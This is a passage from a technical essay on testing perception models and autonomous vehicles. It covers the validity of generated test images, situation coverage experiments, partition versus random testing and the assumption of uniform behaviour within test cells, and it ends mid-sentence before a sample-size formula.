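
A renderer places a child wherever the script specifies, but a generative model may not follow all of its instructions. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a study in which diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, occasionally got the requested clothing colour wrong.

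Even when such mistakes are rare, they can account for most of the apparent failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated images lack the pedestrian they should show, and the detector "misses" all 20. If it also misses 10% of the real pedestrians in the other images, 20 of its 118 apparent failures, or 17%, come from the generator's mistakes. If it misses only 1%, the share rises to about two thirds. This would explain why generated failures are more often invalid when the model under test is good, a finding by Riccio and Tonella that *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) recounts.

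Human checks show the same effect. *DILLEMA* (2025) tests a tool that alters images with generative models. People could still correctly classify 99.7% of a random sample of 300 altered images, but only 82.7% of the images that the tested classifier got wrong.

The results were much worse in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), where a program kept changing generated images until a classifier failed. A diffusion model produced 86 apparent failures on teddy bears, using small changes. Human judges agreed that 79 showed a real object, but only 39 still showed a teddy bear. For pizza, 65 of 71 images still showed pizza. This kind of search pushes images towards the edge of their class, so a generator working from a plain description should do better. None of these results covers a whole combination of attributes, such as a crouching child in fog,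 which gives the generator more attributes to get right.

Automatic filters help remove invalid images, but they can also discard valid ones. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), a program checked whether edited driving images still showed the same road. Measured against human judgments, it wrongly accepted 3% of the images and discarded 18% of the valid ones.

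A generator can also change something the tester wanted to keep fixed. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) deliberately built a generator that made shapes 30% larger when drawing them in a rough style and 21% smaller in a sketchy style. This tripled the apparent influence of style on a model's errors and reduced that of size by two thirds. Similarly, if a generator tends to draw pedestrians smaller when asked for snow, a tester may blame the snow for failures that size caused. Sarkar notes that diffusion models separate such factors less well than renderers do.

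### Whether failures recur on real images

A correct synthetic image can still give the wrong result. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in things like textures, sensors and backgrounds.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared segmentation models' scores on real bad-weather images from ACDC with their scores on Cityscapes images with artificial effects. Averaged over all the effects, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between changed brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did, which suggests that an effect's resemblance to the real condition does not determine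 how well it predicts results.

These correlations show whether the same models do well on both kinds of image, but not whether a model fails equally often on both or in the same scenes. Testing one detector against a fixed limit requires its failure rate, and an estimate of that rate could be far off even with a correlation of 0.87. The artificial fog was also applied uniformly, regardless of distance, so FogDrive's fog may predict real results better.

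Testing a model on generated images can make it look far better than it is if it was trained on images from the same generator. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers entirely on generated images and tested them on new images from the same generator and on real photographs.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
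| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Flux-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |

A team could make this mistake on a smaller scale by using the same generator to fill a gap in its training data and then to test that cell. Mixing in real training images should reduce the error, but the test images should still come from a different source.

The bias can also go the other way. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that models answering questions about several images generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, perhaps because the synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds and object sizes. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four recent generators to recreate photographs of bears and big cats. Networks could easily tell the copies from the originals, and error on the copies was only a rough guide to error on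 real photographs.

A team can measure the gap for its own detector wherever it has both real and rendered images. For example, a team with real photographs of light fog but none of dense fog can render both densities and compare the detector's failure rates on real and rendered light fog. A large difference would be a good reason not to trust the rendered result for dense fog. Close agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulator can be accurate when visibility is 165 metres and wrong when it is 50 metres.

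## Situation coverage for robots and vehicles

The harm from failing to detect a pedestrian depends on the situation. If she is walking along a pavement beside a straight road, the car will probably pass without incident, but if she is stepping into a junction where the car is turning, it may hit her. A single image also can't show how the car's own actions affect what happens next. If the car brakes late, it will be closer to her in the next image and have less time to react.

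*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposes judging tests of robots and vehicles by the situations they include. Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of external situations in which engineers have tested the system. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) describes a situation as a starting state with rules for how it can develop. The sequence of events isn't fixed in advance, because other road users react to what the vehicle does.

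In one of Alexander and colleagues' examples, a courier robot swerves off a road to avoid a pile-up, expecting grass. The grass is covered in snow, and the robot skids towards a crowd of children. If the programmers never thought of snow, the software has no code for it, so tests could execute every line without including snow. Tests based on the written requirements could miss it for the same reason. A separate list of terrain and weather conditions might include it.

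### Junctions and road users

Road layouts can vary almost without limit, so Alexander and colleagues use a simplified example in which roads can leave a junction in only four directions. This gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes: four dead ends, six shapes with two roads, four T-junctions and a crossroads. The example also has four types of road user: car, bicycle, heavy lorry and pedestrian. If the vehicle has to meet each shape and each type of road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If it has to meet each type at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations, which correspond to the cells of a domain model.

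Testers can count a situation as covered before or after a run. Before the run, they can check only that the map contains, for example, a T-junction and a lorry, but the lorry may never reach the junction. After the run, they can check that the vehicle interacted with a lorry at a T-junction. This is better evidence, but such encounters are harder to arrange because they depend on how the run develops.

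A vehicle can pass in all 60 boxes and still have a dangerous fault. For example, its software might not allow for the way a long lorry swings out as it turns. This fault may cause a collision only if the two vehicles arrive from particular directions at particular times, and the boxes record neither. Alexander and colleagues suggest filling each box perhaps ten times, with random variation between runs.

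They also warn that a generator can cover situations with very easy tests, and that it is unclear how much confidence a score below 100% deserves. A convincing criterion needs a theory that supports the uniformity assumption, based for example on what has caused trouble for similar systems. They recommend using situation coverage only alongside other methods, but expect experiments to show that it finds faults cost-effectively.

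### The test loop

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built an automatic test loop in the CARLA simulator. The car under test and another vehicle approach a T-junction on conflicting paths. The test space has 12 combinations of starting points and destinations, and eight weather and road-surface attributes, such as fog density and friction, with six values each. Papers on situation coverage often call the attributes "situation elements" and the values "bins".

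For each run, the generator picks a value for every attribute, CARLA simulates the encounter, and a monitor records any crash. The generator then counts how often it has used each value and makes the less-used ones more likely in the next run. If an attribute had only two values, one used three times so far and the other once, the generator would pick the less-used one with 88% probability.

The model has 12 × 6⁸ cells (about 20 million), too many to fill in any practical number of runs. The generator instead balances the values of each attribute separately.

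### Comparisons with random generation

To test whether steering towards empty cells helps, Hawkins and Alexander seeded the software of a simple simulated car with known faults and compared the results with those of random tests. The car ran in MASON, a Java library for simulating interacting agents, and had to reach a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing the centre line without good reason. They described each map by three distances: from start to target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 216 cells.

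Their coverage-based generator made random maps and simulated only those whose cell was still empty. It checked 20,000 maps in each of five repetitions. The random generator had the same computing time and simulated every map it made. They ran each simulated map seven times, each time with a different fault, such as halving the range at which the car could see road markings.

| Average over five repetitions | Coverage-based | Random |
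| --- | --- | --- |
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

The coverage-based maps each detected slightly more faults on average, but the random method ran more maps. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults per map gives about 860 detections for the coverage-based method and 980 for the random one.

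More than half of the advantage per map came from two faults that affect only overtaking. The coverage-based maps had longer routes because some cells required long distances, and a longer drive gives a car more chances to overtake. Simply requiring longer routes might have worked equally well.

The perfect scores for finding faults are weak evidence. About a third of runs included an accident even with no seeded fault, and when a seeded fault was active, the experiment counted such accidents as finding it. A harmless fault would therefore often have counted as found.

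Tahir and Alexander's car used a camera and a neural network to detect the other vehicle and trigger emergency braking. They seeded three faults and counted the crashes in 100 runs of each kind.

| Seeded fault | Crashes, random | Crashes, coverage-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Detector must be 95% confident | 69 | 58 |
| Only vehicles near the image centre count as hazards | 54 | 51 |
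| Car brakes only when extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random generation led to more crashes for every fault, but the differences could be due to chance. Even the largest difference, 11 crashes, is only about 1.6 standard errors. Some crashes were unavoidable, such as when the other vehicle suddenly turned into the car's path.

Tahir and Alexander argue that even coverage gives more reliable failure rates for each junction situation. This advantage is real but small here, because each of the 12 situations had only about eight runs. If the true crash rate were 30%, an estimate from eight runs would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

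Proma and Alexander (2023) suspected that these faults were too easy to find, so in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* they repeated the experiment in CARLA with milder ones. They raised the confidence threshold from its normal 0.70 to 0.80, rather than to 0.95 as in the earlier experiment. The hazard zone covered the middle 60% of the image instead of 30%, and the car braked at 1.5 metres instead of 1 (the normal setting was 2.5). They expected the coverage-based method to do better, but it again showed no advantage. The methods were about equal on the hazard-zone fault, and random generation revealed more failures overall.

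Their results also varied a lot by chance. In two of three sets of runs without seeded faults, the methods produced similar numbers of failures, but in the other, random generation produced many more. With the braking fault, the coverage-based runs produced 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may be responsible. Braking later can hardly make a car safer, so chance variation was probably at least as large as the effect of the fault.

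### Why higher coverage didn't find more faults

At the T-junction, random generation covered almost every individual value. If it chose among the 12 junction situations with equal probability, the chance of missing a given one in 100 runs would be (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. Combinations are harder to cover. Of the 72 combinations of junction situation and rainfall, 100 random runs would miss about 18. Balancing each attribute separately does little to fill such gaps, but a pairwise covering array would fill them all.

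In MASON, random generation left many cells empty, but filling them made little difference. When Hawkins and Alexander varied coverage between about 38% and 68%, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often runs exposed a fault. This was because the cells had little to do with the faults. For example, the distance from the target to the nearest obstacle has no obvious connection with a fault in reading road markings. Hawkins and Alexander chose their three distances mostly for ease of implementation.

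The faults were also easy to trigger. Hawkins and Alexander seeded 20 faults but used only the seven that stood out from the background accidents. In Tahir and Alexander's experiment, the confidence fault caused 28 extra crashes in 100 coverage-based runs, so ten runs would nearly always include at least one. A better test would use a reliable car with a fault that appears in only one of the 72 combinations of junction and rainfall. A set of 100 random runs would have about a 25% chance of missing that combination.

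Hawkins and Alexander still expect the method to help with mature, complex software, which these experiments don't rule out but do little to support. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that engineers cannot define simple and relevant coverage criteria for autonomous vehicles, and that random testing can't provide sufficient evidence even over very many simulated miles. The good results for random generation don't contradict this, because they came from common faults rather than rare ones.

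Higher situation coverage can conflict with producing more useful tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians who stepped in front of a car. Each test ended once a pedestrian had created a potential collision that the car could still avoid. With only a few pedestrians, those with better decision-making produced more tests with such a collision but lower situation coverage, because the tests ended sooner.

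### Collaborative robots and a drone in a mine

In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) applied situation coverage to a robot arm that carries metal parts from a workbench to a welder. In the factory, a cage separates people from the arm. The simulation had no cage, only a sensor that stopped the arm when someone entered its area.

The monitor tracked five events from a hazard analysis, such as a collision or the arm moving too fast near a person. It gave each event a score from 0 to 1 for how close it came to happening. For the arm moving too fast near a person, the monitor took the lower of the speed and closeness scores at each moment, then the highest of these values over the run. If the two scores peaked together at 0.6 and 0.9, the event would score 0.6.

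Lesage and Alexander compared random generation with five guided searches, using 1,000 runs each. Every method triggered all five events, and all covered between 54% and 55% of the pairs of safety conditions. None could have reached 100%, because the count included impossible pairs, such as a person standing at both the bench and the welder. Hazards were so common that guidance could hardly help. Proma and Alexander add that the searches were guided by the number of safety problems rather than by situation coverage, so the comparison provides little evidence about steering towards empty cells. The tests did reveal that the arm could reach outside its area and hit someone.

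Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, tested a simulated drone that surveys a mine. They described each situation by five attributes with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. The combinations of these values give 32 cells. Their program draws a situation at random, marks its cell, simulates the flight and logs any violation of two rules. The drone must avoid collisions, and it must slow down when it detects a person nearby.

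Proma and colleagues used HAZOP guide words to choose three faults. For "late", they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. For "unintended", they issued a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and the drone hit a wall. For "more", they increased the tolerance for reaching a waypoint, and the drone crashed before the next one. The monitor detected all three violations, but three faults are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the study didn't compare the results with those of another generator. The drone also hit a bar in total darkness.

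With only 32 cells, engineers could run each one, whereas drawing situations at random would take about 130 runs on average to cover them all. For models with more cells, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one language model to propose situations and another to criticise them. After each simulation, the program either varies a situation that proved difficult or tries something new. They report finding more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods.

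### Generated driving worlds

A world model for driving is a neural network that generates what happens next, often as camera images, in response to the car's actions. It can produce many different situations, but not always the ones a tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the situations testers request, those that occur in the simulation, and those backed by valid evidence, meaning a plausible run that is neither a duplicate nor a simulator error. If a tester requests 20 situations, the simulator produces 15 of them, and three of those appear only in invalid runs, valid coverage is 12/20, or 60%.

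The attributes include operating conditions, type of interaction, level of risk, behaviour and type of failure. WM-Cov combines the coverage of single values with that of selected pairs, such as interaction with risk, or behaviour with failure. This measure can show, for example, that a hundred crashes are all of one kind. But it makes coverage depend on how well the car drives, because a car that never hits a pedestrian can't cover that failure or the pairs that include it.

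Cui and colleagues tried several ways of selecting 100 events from 1,219 in a traffic simulation. Of the 1,219 events, 690 were simulator errors that looked like failures.

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Errors or invalid events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

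Selecting for coverage alone was barely better than random selection, as it was in the seeded-fault experiments. WM-Cov also rewards risk and realism and penalises likely simulator errors, so its lack of such errors is partly built into the method. It relies on good labels. In a check of 141 events, the labels for simulator errors were all correct, but overall agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates.

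Cui and colleagues also sent 360 requests to DriveArena, which combines a traffic simulator with a model that generates camera images. They used two driving systems and six descriptions, such as "rainy dusk". DriveArena completed 304 of the 360 requested runs, including 97% of the 5-second runs but only 72% of the 7.5-second runs. The experiment did not test visual realism, so the images from a completed "rainy dusk" run may not look like rainy dusk.

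### Estimating coverage from recorded drives

Companies with vehicles on the road can also measure which situations their fleets have already encountered. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) sorted 90,000 short scenes from Nuro's autonomous vehicles by 68 types of conflict taken from a study of human drivers, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which labelled the remaining 80,000 scenes. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce those labels from data the vehicle's perception system had already computed.

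SCOUT had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80 on the 2,000 scenes held back for testing, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. It took 7.3 seconds per scene, while the larger model took 69.4. On a single graphics card, labelling all 90,000 scenes would take about eight days with SCOUT and 72 with the larger model.

SCOUT's average precision was 82%, so nearly a fifth of its positive labels were wrong. That is accurate enough to find gaps worth investigating, but not to confirm that a rare conflict occurred. SCOUT may also miss conflicts with road users that the perception system failed to detect, because it relies on that system's data.

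## The assumption that a model behaves uniformly within a cell

A combination counts as covered once one image or test run contains it. Testers who treat a pass on that test as evidence about the rest of the cell are assuming that the model behaves uniformly within the cell. Wiesbrock and Großmann illustrate this assumption with a car's brakes, which a tester tries in four speed ranges. A test at 3.1 km/h should have the same outcome as one at 4.9 km/h, because both speeds are in the range from 0 to 5, and the same should hold for 35 and 72 km/h, which are both in the range from 30 to 80. The second claim is questionable even for brakes, since the braking distance at 72 km/h is about four times as long as at 35 km/h.

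The uniformity assumption is part of an older theory of software testing. In *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) start from an exhaustive set of tests and reduce it to a practical size by stating hypotheses about the program. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* names uniformity as one such hypothesis, and adds that stating a hypothesis explicitly helps testers decide which further tests or proofs they need to support it.

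### Three versions of the assumption

The assumption comes in different strengths, and each supports a different claim.

| Version | What it assumes | What it allows testers to claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical outcomes | The model handles every input in the cell correctly, or fails on every one | One passed image is enough for the whole cell |
| Equal rates | The failure rate is the same in every part of the cell that people can name | The measured rate applies to each part, and to any mixture of the parts |
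| Random sampling | The test images are independent random draws from the inputs that the cell will contain in use | The measured rate is an estimate of the cell's average |

Testing with one image per combination assumes that the perception model gives the same outcome on every image with that combination, and those images usually span many cells. In the Bosch model, 1,152 cells show a child at night, but a set of 21 pairwise tests can include only a few such images.

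If a detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in every part of a cell, its miss rate is uniform even though it detects some pedestrians and misses others. The rate would stay at 10% in a city where more people wear dark coats. If the detector missed people in dark coats more often than people in light ones, its miss rate for the cell would rise in that city, even though no attribute in the domain model had changed.

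Random sampling is enough to bound a cell's average failure rate, even if the rate varies widely inside the cell, because each independent draw fails with a probability equal to the average. But random sampling is hard to achieve, since twenty frames of one pedestrian are not independent draws, and a renderer draws only from its own stock of streets and clothes. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) recommend giving every input in a class the same chance, since a tester with a reason to favour some of them should split the class. A uniform draw works for speeds, but a uniform draw from all possible pixel arrays would almost always produce noise, so images have to be drawn from cameras in realistic use.

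### What partition testing can find

In the 1980s and 1990s, software researchers studied what happens when classes don't have identical outcomes. They compared partition testing, which takes a set number of tests from each class, with random testing, which ignores the classes. Suppose that a share *p*ᵢ of all inputs falls in cell *i* and that the program fails on a share θᵢ of those. The overall failure rate is then θ = Σ *p*ᵢθᵢ. With *n*ᵢ random tests in cell *i* and *n* tests in total, the probabilities of finding at least one failure are

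random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − θ₂)^*n*₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^*n*ₖ.

Suppose cell A holds 90% of the inputs and the model fails on 10% of them. Cell B holds the rest, and the model never fails there, so the overall failure rate is 9%. One test in each cell has a 10% chance of finding a failure, while two tests drawn at random from all inputs have a 1 − 0.91² = 17% chance. If the model instead never fails in A and fails on 90% of the inputs in B, the overall rate is still 9%, but one test in each cell is more likely to find a failure than two random tests.

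| Failures occur only in | One test in each cell | Two random tests | Nine tests in A, one in B | Ten random tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 17% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| B | 90% | 17% | 90% | 61.1% |

Nine tests in A and one in B match the sizes of the cells. With such proportional sampling, partition testing never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The chance that all *n* tests pass is the *n*th power of an average pass rate. That average is the arithmetic mean of the cells' pass rates for random testing and the geometric mean, which is never larger, for partition testing. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, established the result for cells of equal size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, extended it to cells of any size and reported that no other way of allocating tests gives this guarantee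 for every program.

A covering array includes icy nights about as often as dry days, even though icy nights are much rarer in driving. This is likely to work well if a detector fails mainly in rare conditions. If the failures are spread over ordinary driving, testing on random images would find them sooner.

Chen and colleagues trace the debate over random testing to two books from 1978 and 1979, one of which recommended it for a program's final tests while the other called it probably the poorest method. The disagreement prompted Duran and Ntafos to run simulations, published in 1984, that Hamlet and Taylor describe and extend. Each cell had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise a rate below 4.9%. In these simulations, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 cells, even though such nearly pure cells should have favoured partition testing. When Hamlet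 and Taylor varied the numbers, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing, and making the cells purer hardly helped. Partition testing had a clearer advantage when the cells with high failure rates were small, because random tests seldom reached them. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing works best when testers already suspect where the failures are. They also warn that one successful test in each of 100 classes justifies high confidence only in a failure rate below about 1 in 25.

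Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, follow similar advice for perception. They look for test images likely to expose defects and keep adding images that lower the model's measured performance. In case studies on stop signs and railway tracks, the scores fell as intended. Such a dataset is useful for debugging, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in use because the images were not chosen at random.

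### Where networks divide images differently

Unlike a tax calculator, a network has no branches of code that match the tester's classes. Training adjusts its weights to reduce errors, and any feature of the pictures that helps reduce them may influence the network's output.

The best-known example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, examined in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The network's AUC, the probability that it gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those who didn't. Four fifths of the positive test images showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been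 treated, rather than the untreated patients who are in danger.

A second network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the cervical ones. These figures imply that cervical fractures accounted for about 7 of the 12 misses, though they made up only 13% of the cases.

Later studies found hidden groups by clustering images that a network represents similarly. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sorted chest X-rays into 15 groups and tested a classifier for enlarged hearts. The classifier's accuracy was about 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. When they split the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, no group had accuracy that low.

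Their most extreme result, from a skin-lesion dataset, needs more caution. The classifier was 5% accurate on one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. Calling nearly all of them malignant would give about that accuracy, and the clustering used the classifier's own predictions, so the group may be little more than a collection of false positives.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, also clustered skin lesions by appearance and found that AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the clusters. The clusters matched the patients' sex and age only weakly. The percentages they give imply that the cluster with an AUC of 0.82 contained only seven malignant lesions, so chance may account for part of the range.

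Clusters and averages can't show which feature of an image caused a failure. Rendered images are better for this because the experimenters control the scene. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which networks misclassified 30 familiar objects in most of their possible poses. *MAPS* tested 20 classifiers on 3D models from 100 object classes. It rendered each 3D model 5,000 times while varying nine properties of the camera, light and background, and measured how far the correct class outscored the highest-scoring other class.

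Camera distance had the largest average effect, and very high or low viewpoints were disproportionately difficult. Lighting mattered less. This order depends partly on how widely the study varied each property, but a cell defined only by lighting and type of object would not fix camera distance or viewpoint height, the two main influences. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet had similar accuracy but reacted quite differently to background saturation and light intensity, so accuracy could be nearly uniform within a cell for one model but not for the other.

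In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background. The accuracy of CLIP, the model that Gannamaneni and colleagues used for labelling, fell by an average of 24 percentage points. It fell by more than 50 points in three classes and hardly at all in three others. Some of the loss may come from faulty edits, but these would have to be spread very unevenly across classes to explain such a large difference. The type of background therefore seems to be an important attribute for some objects, while for others it adds cells unnecessarily.

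A network sometimes receives a different picture from the one the labeller sees. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. If a camera stores a photograph sideways and adds a tag with the correct orientation, a photo viewer turns it upright, but four of the five models receive it sideways. A person labelling "camera orientation" from the viewer would therefore put the upright and sideways files in the same cell. Yet a few rotated photographs lowered the accuracy of all five models, and their confidence did not reliably indicate the problem.

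### Testing for equal rates

Engineers can test whether a model fails at the same rate throughout a cell by splitting the cell by an attribute missing from the domain model. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in one cell. Half of the images come from a clean lens, where it misses 1%, and half from a dirty lens, where it misses 19%. A test set with one random image from this cell would have a 90% chance of showing no failure.

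With 100 random images from each half, the engineers would expect about 1 miss in one half and 19 in the other. If the true rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. With 20 images from each half, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only about 28% of the time. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore poor evidence of uniformity.

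The cell's average is correct as long as half of the images come from dirty lenses. In a muddy winter when 80% do, the miss rate rises to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 19% = 15.4%.

Someone still has to identify the missing attribute, such as the lens. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such attributes: asking an expert to label finer classes in advance, inspecting the errors for a pattern, and clustering the images. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains by inspecting errors. Simple clustering also revealed the pattern, with drains visible in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% in a high-error cluster. On limb X-rays, however, the clusters hardly separated the known subclasses.

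More elaborate clustering can produce groups that are hard to use. When Gannamaneni and colleagues tried DOMINO, the method that Bissoto and colleagues adapted, its top group contained 64% of all the model's misses. They doubt that one concept could explain so many errors, and an engineer would struggle to turn such a group into an attribute.

To detect uneven rates without knowing the attribute, the engineers need groups of images that share it. Images from the same drive are a natural choice because the lens tends to stay clean or dirty throughout. A simple count of failures is not enough, because each random image from the whole cell has a 10% chance of failing, so the number of failures in 200 independent images has the same distribution as if the rate were 10% everywhere.

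They can then fit a beta-binomial model, which lets each drive have its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). If the average rate is μ and each drive has *m* images, the variance in the number of failures per drive is

*m*μ(1 − μ)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is the variance of the drives' rates divided by μ(1 − μ), so it is 0 if all drives have the same rate and grows as the rates spread out. In this example, the rates are 9 percentage points above or below the average, so ρ = 0.09² / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09. With 20 different pedestrians per drive, the variance is 4.9, compared with 1.8 if all drives had the same rate. Forty drives would be more than enough to make the excess obvious.

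The fitted model wouldn't show that the lens is the cause, and its shape could also be misleading. A beta distribution with this average and variance puts about 4% of drives above a 30% failure rate, although no drive in the example exceeds 19%. Repeated frames of the same pedestrian would also create excess variation, so each pedestrian should appear only once.

A difference between two halves doesn't prove that the attribute used to split them caused it. Agarwal and colleagues examined animal photographs that other researchers had divided into "easy" and "hard" backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors they traced to the background was similar, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was a much more common cause.

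One remedy is to keep the other attributes balanced. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that the model doesn't appear to treat a group worse just because that group has harder cases. Engineers could likewise photograph the same scenes through clean and dirty lenses.

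Testers should also check each kind of error separately. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found no significant link between breast density and missed abnormalities, but density affected false alarms. Distorted breast tissue raised the risk of a miss even after the researchers adjusted for density, race and age.

Trying many attributes produces false discoveries. Even if all rates were equal, 20 comparisons at the 5% threshold would produce one significant difference on average. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes the common practice of flagging any subgroup whose average error exceeds the overall average by a fixed amount, and warns that this is sensitive to noise. Engineers can reduce the problem by using one set of images to choose the split and another to measure the rates.

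### Splitting a cell and what it costs

Defenders of the assumption can reply that an uneven cell was too coarse. Adding lens condition as an attribute separates the 1% from the 19%, and engineers can split either half again if it proves uneven. Hamlet and Taylor concede that some finer division would always have separated failing inputs from passing ones.

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, give a procedure for testing and revising the assumption that a system behaves uniformly within a class. Experts first propose classes that they believe to be equivalent. They keep this belief as long as all available tests in a class give consistent results. When a new test contradicts the others, the engineers may split the class, and for neural networks Cheng and Yan offer methods that suggest where to split it.

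This is better than assuming uniformity, because a single test can refute the belief. But if consistency means that all images pass or all fail, few cells will still count as consistent after many tests. At a failure rate of 10%, a cell has only a 12% chance of passing 20 random images without a miss. Even the clean-lens half, with its 1% failure rate, would probably produce at least one miss in 100 images and need another split.

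If engineers split cells until each contained only successes or only failures, they would be sorting images by the detector's results, regardless of what the images show. Hamlet and Taylor compare this reasoning to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. Part of a cell may have no failures only because engineers drew its boundary to exclude them, so they need to test the detector on new images from that part before trusting the absence of failures.

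Splitting cells by a new yes/no attribute also doubles their number. One such attribute for the lens would increase the Bosch model from 9,216 cells to 18,432. At 200 images per cell, the test set would grow from 1.8 million images to 3.7 million. Ten such attributes would split each cell into 1,024, so the 200 images from one original cell would provide only about one image for every five new cells. Every image would also need labels for the new attributes.

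A pairwise covering array would grow much less, perhaps not at all. It would include a dirty lens with each value of every other attribute, but testing a single image of each pair would still assume that every image with that pair gives the same outcome. Splitting only the cell where the problem appeared adds just one cell, but it leaves the effect of a dirty lens in the other 9,215 cells unexamined.

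Splitting the cell hardly improves the chance of finding a failure by itself. In the lens example, two random tests from the whole cell have a 19.0% chance of finding one, and one test from each half gives a 19.8% chance. If the engineers know that the dirty lens is harder and use both tests there, the chance is 34.4%. This agrees with Hamlet and Taylor's finding that knowing where failures are likely is more useful than having more uniform cells.

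There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing cells. In a set of portraits, *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives "young" and "rosy cheeks" as possible distinct subgroups within the narrow group of blond men. Stefani and colleagues suggest a less demanding check for attributes or ranges that engineers have merged to save cells. The engineers temporarily divide these more finely, look for new safety-critical behaviour, and keep the coarse version if they find none. They would need to repeat the check after retraining, since the new network may respond to different features.

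## How many test images each cell needs

Engineers can bound a cell's average failure rate by testing enough random images from it, without assuming that the cell is uniform. This takes far more images than the one per cell that coverage measures usually require. Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

### When every test passes

Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of the inputs in a cell, and that engineers test *n* independent random images from it. All *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below *p*, the engineers need enough images that a model with failure rate *p* would pass them all with a probability of at most α:

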